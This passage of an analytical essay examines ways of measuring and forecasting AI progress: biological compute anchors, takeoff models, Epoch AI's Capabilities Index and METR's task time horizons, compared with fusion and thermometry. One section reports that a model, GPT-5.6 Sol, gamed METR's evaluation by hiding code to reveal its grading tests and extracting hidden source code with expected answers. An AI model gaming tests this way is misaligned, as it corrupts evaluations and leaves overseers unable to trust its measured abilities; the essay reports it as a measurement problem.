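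Cotra's calculation uses rates of progress in chips and algorithms that are set in advance, up to the threshold. Tom Davidson, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that AI would speed up its own development well before that point. His takeoff model keeps a threshold based on biology, with a central value of 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all cognitive work, assuming 2020 algorithms. It adds a second threshold, four orders of magnitude lower, for AI that can do 20% of that work.

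As effective compute rises from the lower threshold to the upper one, AI takes over more tasks in chip and software research. That adds to the research effort, which raises effective compute further. In the model, ideas also get harder to find, which slows this growth because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same type of threshold and adds an economy in which investors choose how much to spend on compute based on the returns they expect.

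Davidson's model originally gave a date of about 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, mostly because both had improved faster than he expected. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years, which looks far too slow next to a central estimate of sixfold a year. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

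A simpler calculation shows how sensitive such dates are to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed as of July 2026 was Grok 4's, from a year earlier, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table converts this to 2020-equivalent FLOP by adjusting for five years of algorithmic progress at the low, central and high rates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It then projects when each total would reach 10³⁶ 2020-equivalent FLOP if algorithmic progress continued at the same rate and raw compute grew fivefold each year.

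| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP | Times short of 10³⁶ | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion | 2038 |
| 6 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 260,000 | 2029 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | 6 | 2025 |

The last date has already passed without AI taking over all cognitive work. Even if the threshold is accepted, the dates span thirteen years. The calculation also leaves out AI's contribution to its own research, which would make the later dates earlier.

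### Whether the anchors hold

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude in training compute. Lawson's requirement for ignition at a given temperature, by contrast, has one value, which changes by a factor of about two for real plasmas. The anchors' wide range affects forecast dates less than its size suggests, because the dates depend on the logarithm of the compute threshold. Effective compute grows by 17 orders of magnitude in under 12 years if it increases 30-fold a year, and in about 24 years if it increases 5-fold a year.

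Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, made a deeper objection in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs, and he cited Moravec's predicted date of 2010 as an example of where such reasoning leads. The fusion comparison supports him, because nothing like Lawson's power balance relates the number of operations to the ability to do science. A developer could spend 10³⁶ FLOP on a badly designed model and get very little.

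Karnofsky, who relied on Cotra's report for his own forecasts, replied that the method is meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so deliberate engineering should not need more compute than evolution used. This is a reasonable argument for an upper limit, but that limit, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is about 200 trillion times Grok 4's compute, so it rules out very little. The low end, the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP, has already proved insufficient, since GPT-4 used about twenty times as much and could not do most of what an adult can. Cotra had expected this, so she adjusted that anchor upward and gave it little weight.

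Her threshold is therefore best read as an attempt to state a wide uncertainty carefully. It did help the debate in one way, because critics could identify the assumption they rejected and replace it with another.

### How compute does on the four tests

Compute should easily pass the test of independence, since anyone who knows the number of chips and days can check a developer's figure, but developers of the leading models have mostly stopped publishing those inputs. Where they disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to fill in a database, but a chart that used those estimates to show scores rising with compute would be partly circular. Outsiders have used Anthropic's total supply of chips to guess that its Mythos model took about 10²⁷ FLOP, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimates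 for the company's recent models.

Compute has a stronger theoretical basis than any other measure of AI, but the theory covers only a model's loss, not its capabilities. A forecaster can say roughly what loss a given method will reach with 10²⁷ FLOP, but not what the finished model will be able to do. Reinforcement learning has made capabilities harder to predict from loss.

The only exact thresholds are legal. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but that number doesn't mark a change in the model itself. Better algorithms also weaken such rules by letting developers train equally capable models with less compute. After reading McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous models trained on smaller ones. The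 biological thresholds also can't be compared directly with the trend, because they are in 2020-equivalent FLOP and the trend is in actual FLOP. Converting between the two produced the thirteen-year range above.

Even an exact biological threshold would show only when somebody could afford the training run. The developer would still need suitable data and problems to train on, enough chips to run the model for its users, and time to test whether it worked. Cotra's method assumes that developers will have solved most of these problems by the time they can pay for the compute. Her report gives reasons for this assumption, but counting FLOP can't confirm them.

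## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a common scale for benchmarks

Benchmarks are closer than training compute to what a forecaster wants to know, because they test the finished model rather than measure what developers put into it. But no single benchmark stays useful for long, so Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is the closest thing so far to the chart of AI's "impressiveness" that Karnofsky did not know how to draw in 2021.

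### Why one benchmark is not enough

In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, school-level word problems, and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, practice problems for a hard American mathematics competition. GSM8K had almost no room left to show improvement. The competition problems were so hard that Llama 3-8B, a much weaker model, also scored 1%.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and recent ones have saturated faster. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, among the hardest tests available. Less than a year later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98%. The remaining 2% leaves too little room to measure whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. A trend line through the scores would also flatten near 100%,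 even if models kept improving at the same rate.

### How the index compares models that took different tests

Examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers, and Epoch AI borrows their method, item response theory. Each model has a capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the three determine the score to expect:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

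This S-shaped curve is known as a sigmoid or logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Solving for capability gives

capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

If a benchmark has a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2. A model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, so the two models are about 3 units apart.

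Any model evaluated on two benchmarks can link them. Suppose model A is evaluated only on an easy benchmark, model C only on a hard one, and model B on both, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

1. A scores 27% on the easy test, so A is 1 unit below its difficulty.
2. B scores 88% on the easy test, so B is 2 units above its difficulty.
3. B scores 27% on the hard test, so the hard test is 1 unit above B and 3 units above the easy test.
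4. C scores 88% on the hard test, so C is 2 units above it and 5 units above the easy test.

C is 6 units more capable than A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score 99% on the easy test and that A would score 2% on the hard one.

The slope depends on how widely the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have an overall difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

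Real scores are noisy, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date or how much compute went into it, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

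Some pairs of benchmarks are only weakly linked. In Epoch AI's illustration of the method with three mathematics benchmarks, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, all between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second. The estimated difference in difficulty between the two therefore depends on the ends of the curve, where a few percentage points in score correspond to a large difference in capability. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help connect the two.

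The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as with the Celsius scale, and does so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

### One number for several skills

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single number to describe each model's capability for simplicity, while acknowledging that no single number can describe a model fully. The formula still works fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Its errors follow a pattern, though. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

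Which model is ahead can depend on the mix of tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives 166 points overall to GPT-6 Astra and 164 to Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two models tied at 53 on its own composite index in September.

By November, Epoch AI estimated a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1. That estimate accounts for noise in the scores but can't account for the chance that another reasonable set of benchmarks would rank the models differently.

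### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI fits its trend to frontier models, those that set a new record when they were released. Among models without reasoning training, the frontier rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. At that release, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

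| Model | Released | ECI (90% range) | Reasoning trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 (133–138) | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 (159–166) | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

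The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the trend, at the top of the range Epoch AI's fit gave for the next record. At 14 points a year, the frontier would not have reached 174 until April 2027. AI's growing role in AI research might explain the jump, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later that month.

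It isn't even certain when the frontier moved above the trend, because a model's score can change when the model hasn't. GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the trend line at Lee's score of 166, but about 4 points above it at the 169 that Epoch AI gave it in November. Epoch AI had switched to a new statistical method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, so new benchmark results probably account for much of the rest of the increase. A 3-point revision is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Similarly, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) implies a score of 57 for GPT-6 Astra in November, 4 points more than in September.

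Revisions of this size matter little over several years, but a good deal to anyone trying to tell from two or three releases whether progress has just sped up.

### Where the equal steps come from

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equality is built into the index's formula. If that description is right, the index is an interval scale in Stevens's sense, and a change in growth from 6 to 14 points a year is a real acceleration.

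IQ scores have the same weakness. Traditional IQ tests rank people by raw score and then map the ranks onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by construction, and nobody has shown that they represent the same increase in intelligence.

The ECI uses a logistic curve in place of the bell curve. This is the conventional choice, but other curves fit test results about as well, including one based on the normal distribution. On the logistic curve, an improvement from 98% to 99.9% on a benchmark is 3.0 times as large as one from 50% to 73%, but on the normal curve it is only 1.7 times as large.

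This is a fairly small problem for the overall picture. Across models, the correlation between ECI scores and simple ranks is about 0.97, so a modest change of curve would leave the chart looking much the same. (A chart of ranks would be a poor substitute, because a company could make progress look faster by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.)

A more troubling assumption of the method is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Going from 22% to 37% must represent about the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 94%, whether the test covers coding or geography. There is no good reason to expect this, and benchmarks follow the curve only roughly. Without the assumption, the scores establish little more than the order of the models. One could then count each point below about 136 as slightly more than two points,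 which would erase the acceleration without changing any model's rank.

School testing shows that this can happen in practice. When examiners link tests for successive school years into one scale, children's scores spread out or bunch together with age, depending on the method. The same children can seem to be speeding up or slowing down, and examiners have little evidence for choosing between methods, even though they have far better data than Epoch AI, with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

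A stricter version of the method, in which all benchmarks had the same slope, could give the steps a definite meaning. One extra point of capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and such a scale is nearly enough for chess because being good at chess mostly means winning games. For AI, the result would be a sound scale of success at answering benchmark questions, but the relation between that success and ability at science or business could still follow almost any increasing curve. For example, the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially while the index has risen in nearly straight lines.

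### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI made its fullest case for an acceleration in April 2026. It took four measures of AI progress and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then judged each curve by how well it predicted later results that were not used in the fit.

Three measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. For these, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. The finding held under several ways of choosing the models, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI did not claim to know the exact rate.

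The fourth measure, built from the second version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this test is unusual because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

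But the WeirdML result is also consistent with the index having sped up partly because its tests moved toward the models' strengths. People write benchmarks to distinguish between existing models. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were improving fastest.

If reasoning ability began to improve by 20 points a year while all other abilities continued at 6, an index that weights the two equally would rise by 13 points a year, and one that gives reasoning four fifths of the weight would rise by about 17. Both rates would be correct, but they measure different mixes of abilities, so a forecaster who compares the early years of the first index with the later years of the second will overstate the change.

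The fitted slopes offer some support for this account. Benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which would be expected if they closely track whatever distinguishes the new models. But they would also be steeper if each covered a narrower range of difficulty, so the evidence is suggestive at best. WeirdML is the only measure that showed no acceleration, and as a single test with a shallow slope, it is also the least exposed to changes in the mix of benchmarks.

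The agreement among the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. The task-length measure combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, so a change of tests could have changed the slope of its trend too.

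The timing is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the acceleration in task length to October of that year.

AI's progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up. Models went from failing nearly all competition problems to solving most of them in little more than a year, and the choice of scale can't account for that change. It is much less clear how much AI capability in general sped up, and the ratio of 14 to 6 shouldn't be treated as a measurement of it.

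### A trend without a threshold

The index is fairly independent of AI developers. Epoch AI publishes its code, runs many of the tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. Some scores still come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of openly downloadable models do this more than others.

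No theory links the score to an outcome. The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Burnham, 2026) lists the reason for this as an open question. The correlation should extend to untested tasks if it comes from a general ability, but it may not if it exists because developers train for the same popular skills at the same time.

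The scale also has no threshold, so a forecaster can use it to measure the speed of progress reasonably well but not the distance left to go. Epoch AI says that an ECI value means nothing by itself, and both fixed points are AI models, so no human level is marked on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended its trend to October 2028 and projected models ahead of GPT-5 by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a firm sense of what tasks such a model could do.

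The last test, what must still happen after a model reaches a given score, can't be applied properly without a threshold. But there is already some evidence of a gap between high scores and doing a job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on tasks from its own staff's work, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

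### How temperature got its scale

Thermometers once had many of the same problems. Mercury freezes in a hard winter and alcohol boils before water does, so each liquid, like a benchmark, covered only part of the range. Where their ranges overlapped, the two liquids did not expand in proportion to each other. A mercury and an alcohol thermometer that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could differ by several degrees in between. Nobody could check which was right against the true temperature, because thermometers were the only way to measure it.

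Physicists resolved this circularity gradually, using better instruments to find flaws in the theory of heat and better theory to correct the instruments. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale based on the work an ideal engine could get from heat, so that the scale did not depend on any particular liquid. Physicists eventually had a temperature scale with equal steps and a true zero that was not an arbitrary choice.

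AI researchers have some advantages over early thermometer makers and psychologists. They can run the same model thousands of times without tiring it, reset it between tests, and remove parts of it to see what changes. The scaling laws for pretraining loss are regular enough to suggest that a deeper theory may exist.

AI benchmarks lack fixed points like the freezing point of water, which is the same on any thermometer, and they keep changing along with the models. Thermometer scales were also only modestly distorted relative to one another, whereas one measure of AI progress rises linearly and another exponentially. Before thermometers existed, people could agree that boiling water was hotter than ice, but Karnofsky found no such agreement among experts about AI results. More than two centuries separated the first thermometers from Thomson's scale, while many forecasts of transformative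 AI concern the next ten years.

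## The length of tasks AI can complete

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no human level marked on its scale. The evaluation group METR instead rates a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model should be able to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and forecasters now extrapolate it more often than any other measure of AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

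The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the AI works unsupervised. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

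1. METR assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them.
2. Skilled professionals, whom METR pays, attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers take 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the task counts as two hours long.
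3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR normally counts those as failures.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

The curve is a logistic function like Epoch AI's, but with human time in place of a fitted difficulty. If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes, then

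ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a reflects the agent's ability, and b is how much the left side falls each time the task's length doubles. Suppose an imaginary agent has a = 4.14 and b = 0.6. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) is 4.14 ÷ 0.6, or 6.9, and the agent's 50% horizon is about 120 minutes. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so log₂(t) is (4.14 − 1.39) ÷ 0.6, or 4.58, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The agent should succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones.

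The same curve would put its 99% horizon at 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. As METR pointed out in January 2026, a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately. If the imaginary agent starts to solve a few very long tasks, the best fit might flatten to b = 0.5 with the same 50% horizon. The agent's 80% horizon would then drop from 24 minutes to 18, although it has got no worse at short tasks.

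A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may also succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Something besides length therefore affects whether a given model can complete a task.

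### How fast the horizon has grown

In METR's current figures, the horizon is about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later estimates vary with the period and tasks used. The yearly growth in the table is calculated from the doubling times.

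| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Frontier models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The differences matter a great deal to a forecaster because a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years at the slowest of these rates and just over a year and a half at the fastest.

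Part of the change between the first two suites came from the tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated models it had already measured. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The models had not changed, but lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The revised doubling time was still within the statistical error of the old one.

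The newest estimate comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and others that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

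That is consistent with the older readings. Task length rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This is 2.9 doublings in roughly ten months, or one every three and a half months. The new doubling time also falls between the two from January, so it doesn't suggest that progress accelerated further in 2026. But the readings come from different task suites, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

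Extending METR's long-run trend has so far underestimated progress, whereas extending the tokamak curve gave dates for ignition that were far too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose compute forecasts appear above and who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put the chance of more than about 40 hours at one in five. Seven weeks later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By November the best models had horizons of about 40 hours.

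### When the tasks ran out

METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. By early 2026, it had few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval spans more than a year of progress.

Because there were so few failures, small statistical choices affected the estimates more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

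A month later METR tried only to set an upper limit on the length of tasks Claude Mythos 5 could complete. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. METR concluded that it couldn't set that limit without writing more hard tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different weakness in the time-horizon measure. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts the runs in which it cheated.

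| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at the rate in the November update. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it isn't a neutral choice. Counting them as failures is defensible, since the model didn't do the work, but it might have been able to do it honestly. METR called none of the three numbers robust. Fusion measurements don't have this problem, because a plasma can't manipulate the instruments that measure it.

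METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It decided that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is sensible in a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't then count the judgement as fresh evidence for the trend.

### What two reanalyses found

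METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They used METR's 228 tasks, and their curves were better than METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for an AI, a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moves some of them outside METR's original error bars. It changes little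 for the strongest models, so it gives no reason to doubt the recent doubling times in particular.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' fitted abilities, the equivalent of a in the formula, without converting them to time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost exactly, and more closely than METR's chart matched their own corrected horizons. METR's horizons may therefore be ability scores, much like Epoch AI's, labelled in minutes.

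This helps explain why one measure can grow exponentially while the other rises almost linearly. In METR's formula the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), so if b stays constant, equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the horizon grows exponentially. Whether that progress is steady or explosive depends on whether ability or hours is the right measure, and the data can't determine which is right.

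In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's time horizons and doubling times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only a few people finished the task, or when nobody did and the length is a guess. Accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

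Overestimating every task's length by the same factor would not change the doubling time. If METR had overestimated by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long. At 131 days per doubling, a forecaster would only have to move each date about five months later.

An error that grows with the length of the task doesn't cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though he couldn't test this without more data from METR. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, measuring every task against people of the same speed would add one more doubling over that period and shorten the doubling time by about 13%. Guesses about how long people take on long tasks could bias the trend either way, and METR had measured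 human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1.

Neither reanalysis establishes that the trend will keep its shape. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four plausible trends fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR calls a levelling-off curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but fusion researchers in 1978 could also have said that they saw no sign of a slowdown in the triple product.

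### Why an hour is not a physical unit here

Task length is on a ratio scale, so a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one, but a model with a ten-hour horizon isn't twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon. It may be slightly better or vastly better, depending on how much harder the longer tasks are for AI. Lewis (2026) makes this objection to every measure of AI in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is direct evidence for it. Nguyen and Fithian mention that people have compared METR's chart to Moore's law and to the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air. Moore's law tracks a count and the Keeling curve a concentration, whereas METR's chart shows a statistical estimate.

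The measured task lengths also depend on who was timed. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to highly ranked universities, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that its times probably overstate what an expert would need in an everyday job. If engineers who already knew the code took a third as long on every task, such as 40 minutes instead of two hours, timing only them would make every horizon a third as long, with no change in any model.

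Fusion had a similar problem because Japanese and American researchers used different conventions for confinement time, but physicists could convert one into the other. Nobody has an equation that converts a newcomer's hours into an expert's, and the ratio surely differs from task to task.

A model's time horizon also depends on the field. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with questions about videos and a study of a broad range of jobs by Mertens and colleagues, both of which found that human time was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming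 puzzles and found it useful for ranking models, but warns that the resulting horizons are summaries of one benchmark and depend on the choice of people and problems.

Fixing the success rate at 50% also makes it harder to judge how close AI is to human level, because people fail more often at long tasks too. A model could match them at every length and still have a 50% horizon of only a few days. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing AI with people at each length instead, and concludes that METR's fixed success rates probably understate progress toward human level. The absolute horizons in that analysis, including the one in its title (more than 800,000 years), are very sensitive to the human data. Its estimated date for reaching human level on software tasks moved less, from early to late 2026, when AI was compared with a stronger group of people.

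### Who can check the number, and what it should reach

METR is independent of the companies whose models it tests, and it publishes its analysis code and much of its data. For most of the chart's history, this made the horizon one of the better-checked numbers in AI. METR's assessments have become less independent as it has run out of tasks. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

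The nearest thing to a theory of the horizon is that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Success then halves with every additional horizon's length:

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at a quarter of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 2.6 hours. The Project Euler study tested this rule against METR's logistic curve. The two ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. So the rule is plausible, but it says nothing about what sets h or how fast h should grow. Lawson could calculate from the properties of a plasma what gain it would reach. Nobody can calculate a model's horizon from its design and training.

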